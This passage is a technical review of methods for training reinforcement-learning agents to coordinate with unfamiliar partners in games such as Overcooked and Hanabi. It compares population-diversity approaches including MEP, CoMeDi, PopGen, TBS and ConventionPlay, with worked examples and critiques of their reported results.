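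FCP's agent did much worse when it trained only with finished partners and not with their earlier versions. Paired with a model trained to imitate human players, it delivered 4.7 soups per game instead of 10.6. With an untrained partner, it delivered 1.0 instead of 8.6. Varying the size and memory of the partners' networks made up for part of this loss, but added nothing when the earlier versions were included.

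FCP relies on chance to find different conventions. Teiletche, Ryu and colleagues (2026), in *POPGEN*, tested this in a game where two players must meet at one of four equally good landmarks. They trained five groups of four self-play agents. Each group covered 2.8 landmarks on average, and in one group all four agents chose the same landmark.

The average is about what chance alone would produce, although Teiletche and colleagues describe this as a collapse. Four independent random choices among four landmarks cover 2.7 of them on average. It would take 16 agents to have a 95% chance of covering all four, and more if training reaches some conventions less often than others.

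### Rewarding partners for acting differently

Zhao, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Maximum Entropy Population-Based Training for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination*, add a bonus for unusual behaviour. Their method, MEP, calculates the population's average strategy,

π̄(*a* | *s*) = (1/*n*) Σᵢ πᵢ(*a* | *s*),

and trains each of the *n* partners in self-play with the reward R − α log π̄(*a* | *s*). An action that the population takes 10% of the time earns a bonus of 2.3α, and one that it takes 90% of the time earns 0.1α. Together, these bonuses push up the *entropy* of the average strategy, a measure of how evenly it spreads its choices.

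| Population of two drivers | Entropy of the average strategy | Self-play score |
|---|---|---|
| both keep left | 0 | 1 |
| one keeps left, one keeps right | 0.69 | 1 |
| both toss a coin | 0.69 | 0.5 |

The bonus can't distinguish two drivers with different conventions from two drivers who act at random. Only the game's own reward favours the former, so the weight α matters. When Zhao and colleagues raised α from 0 to 0.05, the entropy in the Counter Circuit kitchen rose from 0.99 to 1.79, the maximum possible with six actions. Competent cooks would have to disagree at almost every step to produce such an even average, so these partners were probably acting close to randomly. In Cramped Room, the entropy rose only from 0.97 to 1.13.

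In MEP's second stage, the agent trains more often with partners it does badly with. The program ranks the partners from easiest to hardest by the agent's score with them and, in the simplest version, samples them in proportion to their rank. With four partners, the easiest gets 10% of the games and the hardest 40%. This stops the agent from neglecting difficult partners to score more with easy ones. But a partner that stands still all game is also difficult, and the agent learns little from training with it. A similar problem seems to have hurt TALENTS in Forced Coordination.

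*Trajectory Diversity for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Lupu, Cui and colleagues, 2021) introduces Trajectory Diversity (TrajeDi), which builds on the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*. This divergence is the entropy of the average strategy minus the average entropy of the individual strategies. The two coin-tossing drivers now score 0.69 − 0.69 = 0, while the drivers with different conventions still score 0.69. TrajeDi compares whole courses of play instead of single actions.

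In Hanabi, Lupu and colleagues started from agents trained with other-play, which averaged 23.65 in cross-play. Agents trained to play with a pool of these averaged 23.66, and adding the diversity objective raised the average to 24.09. The pool therefore helped only when its members were trained to differ, though the gain was less than half a point and the test partners came from the same method.

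Both methods can treat a trivial difference as an important one. Sarkar and colleagues give the example of two Overcooked teams that divide the work the same way but walk different routes. A cook from one team could join the other without trouble, so an agent gains little from training with both.

They also built a game in which two players secretly choose left or right several times. Many combinations of moves lead to one payoff and work well together, while a single combination leads to another and works poorly with the rest. A method that compared action probabilities typically filled its population with variants of the common solution and missed the other.

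### Rewarding incompatibility

*Generating Diverse Cooperative Agents by Learning Incompatible Policies* (Charakorn, Manoonpong and Dilokthanakul, 2023) measures how different two strategies are by the score they get when paired. It proves that incompatible strategies can't be similar. Strategies that differ can still be compatible, as the two cooking teams show.

Their method, LIPO, trains the whole population at once, rewarding high scores in self-play and low scores between members. CoMeDi, the method of Sarkar and colleagues, adds one strategy at a time and keeps the earlier ones frozen. According to *Efficient Generation of Diverse Cooperative Agents with World Models* (2025), this makes training more stable. Leaving aside a correction that comes later, CoMeDi chooses the new strategy π to maximise

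J(π, π) − α max_*j* J(π, π*ⱼ*),

where the maximum runs over the strategies already in the population. It therefore penalises only the score with the most compatible of them.

Suppose two colleagues on the top floor of an office want to meet outside. They score 10 if they meet at the front door, 8 if they meet at the back door, which is further away, and 0 if they miss each other. They can reach the front door by the lift or the stairs. The game has three conventions, with these scores:

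| | Lift, front door | Stairs, front door | Back door |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Lift, front door** | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| **Stairs, front door** | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| **Back door** | 0 | 0 | 8 |

If the population already contains the lift strategy and α = 1, the candidates for the next place score as follows:

| Candidate | Self-play | With the lift strategy | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift, front door | 10 | 10 | 0 |
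| Stairs, front door | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Back door | 8 | 0 | 8 |

The back door scores highest, although it earns less in self-play. If the weight α were below 0.2, another front-door strategy would score higher. A method that rewarded any difference in actions might have picked the stairs. Once the population also contains the back door, all three candidates score 0, so there is nothing left to add.

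Sarkar and colleagues derive the objective from how well a population covers the strangers an agent may meet. For each possible stranger, take the score of the population member that does best with it. Adding π raises the average of these scores by at least

*p* × [J(π, π) − max_*j* J(π, π*ⱼ*)],

where *p* is the probability of meeting a stranger who plays π. If 30% of strangers use the back door, adding it gains at least 0.3 × 8 = 2.4 points. Nobody knows *p* in advance, so the training objective leaves it out.

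Training partners to be incompatible can still lead to poor coverage. *Minimum Coverage Sets for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents* (2023) analyses a game in which players meet in one of four corners that don't all give the same reward. A population with one strategy per corner scores 36 − 48α on LIPO's objective. A population that covers only two corners, each twice, scores 40 − 40α, which is higher for every positive α. LIPO's objective would therefore rank the second population higher, and an agent trained with that population would be unprepared for partners who go to the other two corners.

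### Sabotage and mixed play

The missing factor *p* also allows a kind of cheating. For example, a colleague might wave before leaving the office, which takes half a point off the score. If the other person waves back, both take the lift to the front door. If not, the colleague stays upstairs. This strategy scores 9.5 with its copy and 0 with the lift strategy, which doesn't include a wave, so its objective is 9.5. That is higher than the back door's 8, even though the waving strategy uses the same door as the lift strategy.

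Sarkar and colleagues call such a signal a *handshake*. An agent can learn one easily because training rewards it for scoring high with its copy and low with everyone else. In Hanabi, saboteurs deliberately play cards that don't fit, which ends the game early. Real strangers are very unlikely to sabotage a game like this, so a population full of saboteurs prepares an agent poorly for meeting them.

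CoMeDi prevents this with *mixed play*, which works as follows:

1. The program picks a random moment in the game.
2. Until then, it draws each player's actions at random from self-play or from play with the earlier convention. It doesn't use these moves for training.
3. From that moment on, both players follow the new strategy, and training rewards them for the points they score.

The players get no notice of the switch. A missing handshake might now mean that the partner is about to cooperate, so the new strategy can lose points by refusing to cooperate.

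The complete objective adds β J_M, where J_M is the expected score in mixed play and β is its weight. Suppose that in half of the mixed games, the switch comes after a missed wave. The waving strategy then scores 0 in those games and 9.5 in the others, an average of 4.75. If the other two strategies always recover in time, they score their usual 8 and 10. With α = 1, the totals are:

| Candidate | β = 0 | β = 1 | β = 5 |
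|---|---|---|---|
| Wave, then front door | 9.5 | 14.25 | 33.25 |
| Back door | 8 | 16 | 48 |
| Lift, front door | 0 | 10 | 50 |

Without mixed play, training selects the saboteur. With a moderate weight on mixed play, it selects the back door, and with too high a weight, it selects a copy of the existing strategy.

Sarkar and colleagues found the same pattern in a game where two players on a line of five positions try to land on the same position. Both must move every turn, and stepping off the line ends the game with a large penalty. The researchers trained a second convention to be incompatible with the first.

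| Weight β | Self-play score (maximum 2) | Games sabotaged with the first convention | Games played perfectly with the first convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.62 | 16% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 1.81 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 1.90 | 0% | 24% |

They also paired the resulting conventions with a hand-written player that tended to go left. The first convention scored only 0.38 with this player. The second scored 1.13 without mixed play and 1.38 with a mixed-play weight of 0.5, so removing sabotage also helped it work with a partner it had never met.

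Mixed play has a drawback in games where some mistakes are irreversible. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents*, tried CoMeDi in a kitchen that offers both onion soup and tomato soup, and none of CoMeDi's strategies used tomatoes. Liang and colleagues explain that onion cooks and tomato cooks can ruin a dish together, leaving the game in a state it can't recover from. Mixed play starts some games from such states, so it probably penalised a tomato strategy that would have been a legitimate addition.

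*Adversarial Diversity in Hanabi* (2023) also reports that incompatibility training produced agents that merely recognised whether they were playing with copies of themselves. To prevent this, the paper makes agents reinterpret past moves, much as off-belief learning does, so that the moves no longer reveal whether the partner is a stranger. The method requires hidden information, which Overcooked doesn't have.

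In CoMeDi's second stage, the final agent learns from self-play and from imitating games played by each member of the population, instead of playing with the members as is usual. Sarkar and colleagues leave for future work an agent that uses past interactions to adapt to its partner.

### Partners with different goals

Methods that reward high self-play scores are unlikely to produce a cook who fills pots and never serves, because two such cooks playing together would score zero. But a person might well play this way and leave the serving to their partner.

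*Hidden-utility self-play* (HSP), from *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023), can create diverse partners. Two players train together, one with the game's real reward and the other with a different, hidden reward, such as points for every onion it puts in a pot. Training aims for an equilibrium in which neither player could increase its own reward by changing only its own behavior. Repeating this with other hidden rewards produces partners with different habits.

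The paper argues that a suitable hidden reward can produce any human strategy that is consistent and doesn't adapt to the partner. The argument doesn't cover people who change their behaviour during a game, or settle which rewards to try. Sarkar and colleagues object that somebody must specify the range of possible rewards, which may be impractical in complex games.

### Sampling partners from a generative model

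All these methods produce a fixed number of partners. GAMMA, a method by Liang and colleagues that was compared with TALENTS, uses those partners to generate an unlimited number of new ones. Like TALENTS, it trains a variational autoencoder on recorded games and creates a new partner for each training game by drawing a random *z*, the short list of numbers that describes a strategy.

This can fill gaps between known strategies. If the recordings include a slow cook and a fast one, values of *z* in between may produce a cook of medium speed. It is less clear what kind of driver the values between one who keeps left and one who keeps right should produce, since a driver who mixed the two conventions would be useless as a partner.

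Liang and colleagues first train the model on simulated partners, then adjust it with 20 to 50 recorded human games. They average the *z* values of the human games and draw new partners from near that average. The agent then practises mostly with partners that resemble people, without needing the thousands of human games that training from scratch might take.

When tested with a model of a human player, agents trained on GAMMA's partners generally did better than agents trained directly on the FCP, MEP or CoMeDi populations that GAMMA had learned from. The gap was largest in the two most complex kitchens. Liang and colleagues also tested the agents with people. GAMMA still depends on the recordings it learns from. When it learned from CoMeDi's population in the kitchen with two soups, it never produced a partner that used tomatoes either.

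### PopGen: partners written by a language model

A person asked for different ways to play Overcooked could easily list several, such as fetching all the onions or waiting to serve. PopGen, which Teiletche and colleagues presented in October 2026, gets a language model to do this:

1. The model reads a description of the game and proposes many more styles of play than needed, along with an estimate of how likely each one is.
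2. It selects the best candidates.
3. For each one, it writes a short Python program that plays in this style.
4. The program plays several games with a scripted partner. A model that can read images judges in how many of them it followed the description.
5. If the share is too low, another model suggests improvements and the first one rewrites the program. This repeats until the share is high enough or the attempts run out.

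The finished programs become frozen training partners for an agent with memory, with MEP's rule for giving difficult partners more games.

Teiletche and colleagues tested populations of four partners in the landmark game, two games about collecting food or hunting prey, and a large Overcooked kitchen. FCP had twelve partners because it kept three versions of each of four agents. The test partners in each game were four programs written without a language model. The table shows the agent's score with its worst partner in each run, averaged over five training runs.

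| Game | PopGen | Self-play population | FCP | MEP | CoMeDi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmarks | 1.41 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.62 | 1.40 |
| Food | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.49 |
| Prey | 1.33 | 1.04 | 1.07 | 0.98 | 0.64 |
| Overcooked | 31.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.3 | 11.2 |

PopGen has the highest worst-case score in every game, but its lead in the landmark game is negligible. The Overcooked result varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 44.6. Since scores can't be negative, some runs must have scored far below the average.

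The PopGen agent changed its behaviour to suit its partner. When the partner loaded and started the pot, the agent served about eight soups per game and added almost no onions. When the partner did the serving, the agent added about five onions and served nothing. It did much worse with a partner who filled the pot but never started it, because the agent rarely started it either.

The comparison with self-play and FCP in Overcooked may make PopGen look better than it is. The self-play partners spent most of their time on onions and almost never served a soup, even when paired with copies of themselves. Teiletche and colleagues attribute this to a lack of diversity, but it may also mean that these partners hadn't finished learning the game.

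CoMeDi is a stronger competitor to PopGen here. Its agent averaged 313 with its training partners, compared with 212 for PopGen's. With the test partners, CoMeDi's average fell to 86 and PopGen's to 121. CoMeDi still scored higher with the two test partners that specialised in serving, getting 141 and 112, while PopGen got 53 with each.

Teiletche and colleagues also varied the number of different training partners in Overcooked between one and eight. They filled the remaining places in a pool of eight with copies, so the amount of training stayed the same. Every agent trained with only one or two different partners failed completely with at least one test partner. With three or more, the worst-case score rose sharply, to as much as 39 on average. Adding a fourth partner increased the average score by 34%, and further partners added little.

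This levelling off is probably due more to the kitchen than to populations in general, because the kitchen has only a few jobs and the four test partners differ mainly in which jobs they do. A game with more possible conventions would presumably need more partners.

In another comparison, the language model wrote reward functions instead of programs, and partners learned to play by reinforcement learning on those rewards. They followed their descriptions in 43% of games, compared with 66% for the programs, and agents trained with them did worse in all four games than agents trained with the programs. This suggests that choosing a reward is a hard way to produce a particular style of play, which is also a concern for hidden-utility partners. Teiletche and colleagues tested only scripted partners and say that a study with people is still needed.

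### Scalable Population Training

Hanabi has many more conventions than a small kitchen, so covering them requires a larger population of partners. Large populations of neural networks take up a lot of memory. Hui, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Evolving Games*, reduce the memory needed with Scalable Population Training (ScaPT). All partners share one large network and each has its own small output module, so adding a partner only requires adding another module.

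Partners that share so much could easily become identical, so when one module chooses an action during training, ScaPT lowers the value that the other modules assign to that action in the same situation. Without this penalty, the probability that two partners chose the same action quickly rose to 1. A penalty weight of 1 kept the partners different. A weight of 10 made them worse at the game without making them more diverse, which makes sense because some situations have only one good move.

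ScaPT also trains the agent and its partners at the same time instead of in two stages. Hui and colleagues got the best results when the agent played with a copy of itself as well as with the population.

The first comparison used a server with 128 GB of main memory and 48 GB of graphics memory. In five-player Hanabi, the usual versions of MEP and TrajeDi could fit only one partner in memory, while ScaPT could fit eight. When tested with 40 agents produced by four ordinary self-play methods, ScaPT's agent scored 11.39, MEP's 6.69 and TrajeDi's 4.22.

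Then they gave all three methods the shared network and varied the population size. These are the five-player scores with the same 40 agents:

| Partners in the population | TrajeDi | MEP | ScaPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.71 | 7.08 | 6.18 |
| 5 | 8.38 | 8.84 | 11.35 |
| 8 | 9.86 | 10.48 | 11.39 |
| 15 | 9.01 | 8.25 | 9.10 |

Increasing the population from two partners to five helped a lot, especially for TrajeDi and ScaPT. A further increase to eight helped less, and all three methods did worse with 15. Hui and colleagues don't explain the drop, but it may have happened because training lasted equally long for every population size, which gave each of 15 partners about a third as much practice as each of five.

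Much of ScaPT's advantage came from fitting more partners into memory. In two-player Hanabi, when ScaPT and MEP each had five partners and used the same shared network, ScaPT scored 15.95 with the 40 outside agents and MEP scored 15.64, with standard errors of about 3. In the same test, off-belief learning scored 23.80 when agents from separate runs of the method played together, but only 3.80 with the outside agents.

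## Experiments on whether diversity produces adaptation

All the methods for building populations assume that an agent will cope better with strangers if it has trained with more varied partners. Researchers have tested this by measuring the diversity of training populations and comparing the agents that trained with them. Greater diversity has helped in some experiments and hurt in others, and it often fails to produce an agent that adapts at all.

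### Measuring diversity in four games

In *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, McKee, Leibo and colleagues (2022) used four grid games. The first was Overcooked, and the second was an eight-player traffic game like the one Lerer and Peysakhovich used. In the third, HarvestPatch, six players pick apples that grow back only if other apples remain nearby, so each player gains by picking greedily but the group does better with restraint. The fourth was a two-against-two version of Capture the Flag.

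To compare populations across such different games, they introduced a measure called *expected action variation*:

1. Put each agent in the same situation many times and record how often it chooses each action.
2. For each pair of agents, calculate the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between their action probabilities.
3. Average this over many situations and over all pairs.

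The result is 0 if all agents behave identically and 1 if no two agents ever choose the same action in the same situation. For example, a driver who goes left 90% of the time and one who goes left 20% of the time are 0.7 apart.

McKee and colleagues trained populations of one, two, four and eight agents, and also 16 in Capture the Flag. Larger populations tended to be more diverse. Giving agents an extra internal reward for reaching a target division of the group's rewards also increased diversity. Training with a more diverse population improved performance in some games but not all.

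As with MEP and TrajeDi, trivial differences can count as much as important ones, so a population can score high on diversity without giving an agent much reason to adapt.

### A more diverse population with worse results

Hedayatian, Bhatt and colleagues built a training population to be as diverse as possible. Their paper, *On the Interplay of Training Population Diversity, Theory of Mind, and Zero-Shot Coordination*, appeared in *ToM4AI 2026* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2026), a workshop volume on theory of mind, the ability to infer what others believe, want and intend.

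They used a *quality diversity* algorithm, which searches for solutions that are good at a task in as many different ways as possible. In Overcooked, it worked as follows:

1. The program starts from a trained agent and creates new teams by changing only the last layer of the agents' networks.
2. Each team plays, and the program counts the onions it fetches, the dishes it fetches and the ingredients it puts in pots, up to 10 of each.
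3. These three counts assign the team to one of 1,000 cells in an archive. The program keeps the team if the cell is empty or if the team scores higher than the one already there.
4. The program creates further teams by varying those that improved the archive and by swapping members between stored teams.

After 25,000 candidate teams, the archive covered many different ways to divide the work. Hedayatian and colleagues then trained an agent with memory to play with this population. They trained other agents the same way with existing populations of 36 agents each, built with FCP, MEP, TrajeDi and HSP. They tested all the trained agents with held-out partners from a public benchmark and averaged the results over six kitchens.

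| Population | Variance in skill | Spread of subtasks | Effect of swapping the partner | Score with held-out partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCP | 16.36 | 7.46 | 11.84 | 0.38 |
| MEP | 16.97 | 6.65 | 9.82 | 0.47 |
| TrajeDi | 16.24 | 7.24 | 6.59 | 0.46 |
| HSP | 14.32 | 8.61 | 32.81 | 0.51 |
| Quality diversity | 4.77 | 10.34 | −8.55 | 0.24 |

The spread of subtasks measures how widely the teams differ in what they do, such as how often they fetch onions or serve soup. The quality diversity population had by far the widest spread, but its agent scored lowest with unfamiliar partners. Across the five populations, the score had a rank correlation of −0.4 with the spread of subtasks and 0.3 with variance in skill.

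To find out whether the agents had learned to model their partners, Hedayatian and colleagues replaced the partner halfway through a game. They calculated

Δ*ᵢⱼ* = J*ᵢᵢ* − J*ᵢⱼ*,

where J*ᵢᵢ* is the agent's average score when it plays the whole game with partner *i*, and J*ᵢⱼ* is its average score when partner *j* takes over for the second half. If the agent has formed expectations about partner *i*, they will be wrong for partner *j*, and the score should fall. The fourth column of the table gives the average of Δ*ᵢⱼ* over all pairs. Its rank correlation with the score was 0.7, which they take as evidence that a good training population is one that makes the agent learn to model its partners.

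Five populations are too few to establish this. If the two rankings were unrelated, a correlation of 0.7 or more would still occur about 12% of the time. The result also depends heavily on the quality diversity population. Without it, the correlation for partner modelling falls to 0.4, and the correlation for the spread of subtasks rises from −0.4 to 0.2. The experiment is therefore a clear counterexample to the claim that more diversity is always better, but only weak evidence about what to measure instead.

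The swap test is also a flawed measure of adaptation. An agent that noticed the change and adjusted at once would lose almost nothing, so its result would be nearly the same as that of an agent that ignored its partners. TALENTS kept up in a similar test because it revised its belief quickly, which would lower its score on this measure. A large drop shows that the agent's behaviour depends on what it saw earlier, but not that it adapts well.

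A negative value, like the one for the quality diversity population, means the agent scored higher when the partner changed. Perhaps some of these partners filled pots and others served, so the second partner could finish what the first had started.

Hedayatian and colleagues suggest that the agent trained with the quality diversity population behaved the same way with every partner. How they built the population may help explain this. Its members were all copies of one trained agent with a modified last layer, so they may have shared habits that the three counts didn't measure, such as which direction they walked around the kitchen. They also varied much less in skill than members of the other populations, and FCP's results had shown that an agent gains a lot from training with partners who are still learning.

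### Why agents settle for one strategy

*Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues, 2026) uses a small communication game to explain how agents end up behaving the same way with every partner. An agent that could use everything it saw in training would have no reason to do this.

The game has 16 rounds and two players, Alice and Bob. In each round, Alice sees a random number from 1 to 4 and sends Bob one of four symbols, A to D. Bob then guesses the number. A correct guess earns 1 and a wrong one loses 1. Either player can opt out of a round for 0. After each round, Bob learns the true number. Different pairs that train together develop different codes.

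Suppose the population contains two Alices who use the same symbols for 1 and 4 but have swapped the symbols for 2 and 3. A Bob who never adapts can guess when he sees one of the two shared symbols and opt out otherwise, for an average of 8 points per game. A Bob who remembers what he has seen needs to opt out only once, the first time he sees one of the swapped symbols. After that he knows the whole code, so he averages about 15.

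Now suppose the population contains all 24 one-to-one codes in equal numbers. Any fixed guess is right a quarter of the time and loses half a point on average, so a Bob who never adapts should always opt out. A Bob who learns the code can opt out for the first three new symbols and work out the fourth by elimination.

| Codes in the population | Best score without adapting | Score when learning the code |
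|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | about 15 |
| 24 | 0 | about 13 |

Greater diversity makes adaptation more valuable here, increasing the benefit from 7 points to 13, but it also makes adaptation harder to learn. Bob has to remember which number went with each symbol and use this when the symbol comes up again. Until he can do both, he loses points by guessing, so training probably teaches him to opt out. Once he always opts out, he can no longer discover that guessing could earn him points. Ni and colleagues call such a static generalist a *local optimum*, a strategy that training settles on because every small change makes it worse. PACE's exploration reward addressed a similar problem in the kitchen where the agent had to walk around a wall.

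Ni and colleagues trained a single Bob with pools of different sizes and tested him with Alices from a separate pool. With a small pool, he did about as well as their own method. As the pool grew, he fell behind and behaved more and more like a static generalist. The memory in his network would have allowed him to adapt, but training didn't teach him to use it.

### Training specialists and choosing between them

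Ni and colleagues' remedy, TBS (theory-of-mind-based best response selection), trains several specialists rather than training one network to learn every response. A separate system selects which specialist plays.

The program first groups the partners by how well they play together. For two teams A and B, each with a player 1 and a player 2, it calculates the similarity

*s*(A, B) = [J(A₁, B₂) + J(B₁, A₂)] / [J(A₁, A₂) + J(B₁, B₂)].

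The similarity of two strategies is the teams' total score when they exchange members, divided by their total score when they don't. In the example of two colleagues meeting outside their office, the lift and stairs strategies have a similarity of (10 + 10)/(10 + 10) = 1, while the lift and back-door strategies have a similarity of 0/(10 + 8) = 0. The measure would therefore put lift and stairs in one group and the back door in another, a distinction that expected action variation can't make.

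The rest of the method has four steps:

1. A clustering algorithm divides the partners into groups and chooses the number of groups from the similarities.
2. The program trains one specialist for each group, which plays only with partners from that group.
3. It trains a network for each group to predict what a partner from that group will do next, such as fetching an onion or delivering a soup. It also trains one general network on partners from all the groups.
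4. During play, it compares each group's predictions with those of the general network. At every timestep, it hands control to the specialist for the group whose predictions have been closest so far.

The agent starts with a random specialist because it hasn't yet observed its partner. TALENTS scores the groups directly by how well they predicted the partner's actual moves. This agent instead relies on the general network to interpret those moves, so a partner unlike any in the population could mislead it.

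For the main experiment, Ni and colleagues trained ten partners in each of seven Overcooked kitchens, adding random rewards for actions such as picking up plates so that the partners would develop different habits. They then compared TBS with a single agent trained with all ten partners, testing both with ten held-out partners. TBS matched or beat the single agent in six of the seven kitchens when the cooks could see the whole kitchen, and in all seven when they could see only part of it.

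Removing either the groups or the selection during play lowered the average score, so both parts seem to matter. The exact number of groups mattered less, since TBS scored between about 0.7 and 0.8 with two to five groups, on a scale adjusted for differences between kitchens. The score also fell when the agent could switch specialists less often.

Ni and colleagues also varied the population from 5 to 75 partners in Counter Circuit and tested the agents with 25 held-out partners. Both methods improved as the population grew, but TBS improved more. So in Overcooked a single agent can still benefit from additional partners, though it seems not to gain all it could from them. The decline in the communication game is more extreme because the penalty for a wrong guess in that game equals the reward for a right one.

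Part of TBS's advantage may come from additional training. The published settings list the same number of training steps for every agent that learns to respond to partners. If each specialist was trained for that many steps, a set of three had three times as much training as the single agent.

TBS also depends on partners staying in one group. Ni and colleagues found that selection generally improved when it used a longer stretch of the partner's past behaviour. They note that a shorter stretch would let the agent react faster to a partner who changes strategy, but the partners in their experiments had fixed strategies.

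### Varying the task with a single partner

Developers can also vary the task without varying the partner. McKee and colleagues tested this with populations of one, in which an agent plays only with copies of itself. They used a program to generate game levels, such as kitchens with different layouts, and trained agents on 1, 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 of them. They ran each condition ten times and tested the agents on 100 new levels.

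Agents trained on more levels generally did better on new ones. In some games they did worse on the levels they had trained on, since they could no longer memorise a solution for each. McKee and colleagues also mixed agents that had trained on different numbers of levels, and found that the size of this drop in performance depended on the other players.

Training on varied tasks may also help agents work with unfamiliar partners. An agent that has learned to cook in only one kitchen may rely on its partner always putting onions on the same counter. If it trains in a thousand different kitchens, no such habit works in all of them, so it has to watch where the onions are.

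This can't remove conventions that work equally well in every level, such as which side of the road to drive on. For those, the agent still needs to meet partners who do things differently.

### Partners who can follow

Most training populations consist of partners whose strategies are fixed, so the agent learns to follow. It then follows a partner into a poor convention even when the partner could switch to a better one. Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin (2026), in *ConventionPlay*, train an agent to find out whether its partner can switch. They compare the agent to a new chef who can either adopt the kitchen's routine or try to improve it.

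Suppose two players choose between two conventions for 20 rounds. Each earns 1 point per round if both follow the better convention, 0.5 if both follow the worse one and 0 if they differ. The partner starts with the worse one. An agent that adopts the partner's convention immediately earns 10. An agent that plays the better convention for three rounds, then adopts the worse one if the partner hasn't switched, earns 8.5 with a partner who can't switch and 17 with a partner who switches after those three rounds. Trying the better convention first is therefore worthwhile on average if at least about 18% of partners can switch.

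An agent that has trained only with fixed partners has never seen a probe succeed, so it has no reason to make one. ConventionPlay changes the population so that some probes do:

1. It trains a set of partners by self-play and groups them into conventions by how well they play with each other, much as TBS does.
2. It creates a set of followers. Each one trains with partners from some of the conventions, but never all of them, and so learns to adapt to only those.
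3. It trains the final agent with both the fixed partners and the followers.

The agent has to adapt because followers' knowledge is limited. If every follower knew every convention, the agent could insist on the best one. But some followers, for example, know only the second- and third-best conventions, so the agent has to try the most valuable ones and give way when a follower doesn't respond.

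Sriraman and colleagues tested this in three games. In a matrix game, two players try to choose the same one of eight actions for 20 rounds and see only each other's last three actions. In a rendezvous game, they try to meet at one of six landmarks. In a manufacturing game called Task-Relay, they pass an object back and forth and apply tools to it, following one of five production methods. The table gives scores for the versions in which every convention has a different value, as a percentage of each game's range. The K-level column shows scores for the method Cui and colleagues had used in Hanabi.

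| Game | Partners | FCP | K-level | CoMeDi | ConventionPlay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix | fixed | 37.4 | 37.2 | 29.0 | 36.6 |
| Matrix | followers | 24.0 | 25.7 | 48.1 | 52.6 |
| Rendezvous | fixed | 56.5 | 54.3 | 16.6 | 60.6 |
| Rendezvous | followers | 53.7 | 53.1 | 21.0 | 66.1 |
| Task-Relay | fixed | 38.9 | 44.3 | 16.8 | 44.7 |
| Task-Relay | followers | 14.5 | 3.3 | 8.9 | 53.7 |

(No agent could reach 100 with most of these partners, because they didn't know the best convention.)

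ConventionPlay's lead over the other agents when paired with followers was largest in Task-Relay. The other agents often got stuck there because both players kept making non-committal moves while each waited for the other to choose a method.

When a fixed partner followed the worst convention in the matrix game, most of the other methods adopted it within one to three rounds, while ConventionPlay took three to six. Sriraman and colleagues report that this probing reduced performance by 0–5% with fixed partners when conventions differed in value. ConventionPlay trailed by more in one version of Task-Relay, where some conventions were better than others but several were equally good. It scored 74.3, compared with 81.3 for the best alternative, though its results varied by about six points between runs.

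An earlier workshop version of *ConventionPlay*, from April 2026, reported no such loss. With fixed partners in a matrix game with unequal payoffs, it achieved 59.7% of the possible payoff, compared with 47.8% for the best alternative. That version built its followers differently, limiting them by how much their conventions earned, and compared fewer methods. The later result is more plausible, because trying to influence a partner who can't change should lower the payoff.

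In another test, followers could adapt for only a limited number of rounds before committing permanently to an action. ConventionPlay did slightly worse than the leading alternatives when followers committed early, but had a larger advantage the longer they stayed flexible.

### Nested training

*Nested Training for Mutual Adaptation in Human-AI Teaming* (Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues, 2026) also trains an agent with partners that adapt. Training starts with several fixed robot strategies (level 0). Simulated humans then learn to adapt to those robots (level 1), and finally a robot trains with the simulated humans (level 2). Each level stays frozen while the next one trains, so the two sides can't develop conventions that only they share. Biswas and colleagues stop at level 2 because people rarely reason more than two steps deep about each other's beliefs.

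The experiment paired the robot with eight adaptive partners it hadn't met, in a version of Overcooked that neither cook can complete alone. It compared the robot with PACE, with a single agent trained as a generalist, and with two other methods that model the partner, LILI and LIAM. The figures are average success rates over ten rounds of 5 or 25 games.

| Method | 5 games per round | 25 games per round |
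|---|---|---|
| Nested training | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Generalist | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| PACE | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| LILI | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| LIAM | 0 | 0 |

(The 0.98 is the average of the published results for each partner, although the paper's text gives 0.935.)

The simulated humans had learned to wait until the robot revealed which recipe it was making. The level 2 robot learned to expect this and committed to a recipe first. The other agents kept switching between recipes with these partners. PACE's weak result suggests that learning to recognise fixed partners doesn't prepare an agent for a partner that is trying to recognise it.

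Nested training and ConventionPlay train the final agent with different partners. The level 2 robot trains only with partners who wait for it, so committing first is nearly always right. ConventionPlay's agent also trains with partners who never change and with followers who know only some conventions, so it has to find out whether it can lead. Biswas and colleagues report results only with adaptive partners. A robot that always commits first might do badly with a cook who insists on a different recipe, just as FCP's followers do badly with a partner who waits for them.

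Loftin, a co-author of *ConventionPlay*, had also helped prove that no algorithm can learn to cooperate with every adaptive partner. Both methods avoid this limit by preparing for particular kinds of adaptation. They should work as long as real partners follow, wait or insist roughly as the simulated ones did.

### The choice of held-out partners

Many of these comparisons would come out differently with other test partners. The clearest example is the matrix game, where FCP beat CoMeDi by 37.4 to 29.0 with fixed partners but lost by 24.0 to 48.1 with followers.

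Agents also tend to score higher when the test partners resemble the ones they trained with. In the study by Hedayatian and colleagues, HSP's agent scored highest, but the benchmark produced its test partners in much the same way as HSP produces its training partners. The agent may have scored highest because HSP produces good training partners, or because it had already met partners like those in the test. The result for quality diversity has the same weakness, since its agent might have done better with test partners who differed in how many onions they fetched.

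Ni and colleagues generated their ten held-out partners by the same method as their ten training partners, but with different random rewards. Their results show that TBS can handle new partners of the kind it trained with. The size of TALENTS's lead also depended on how closely the training partners resembled the test partners.

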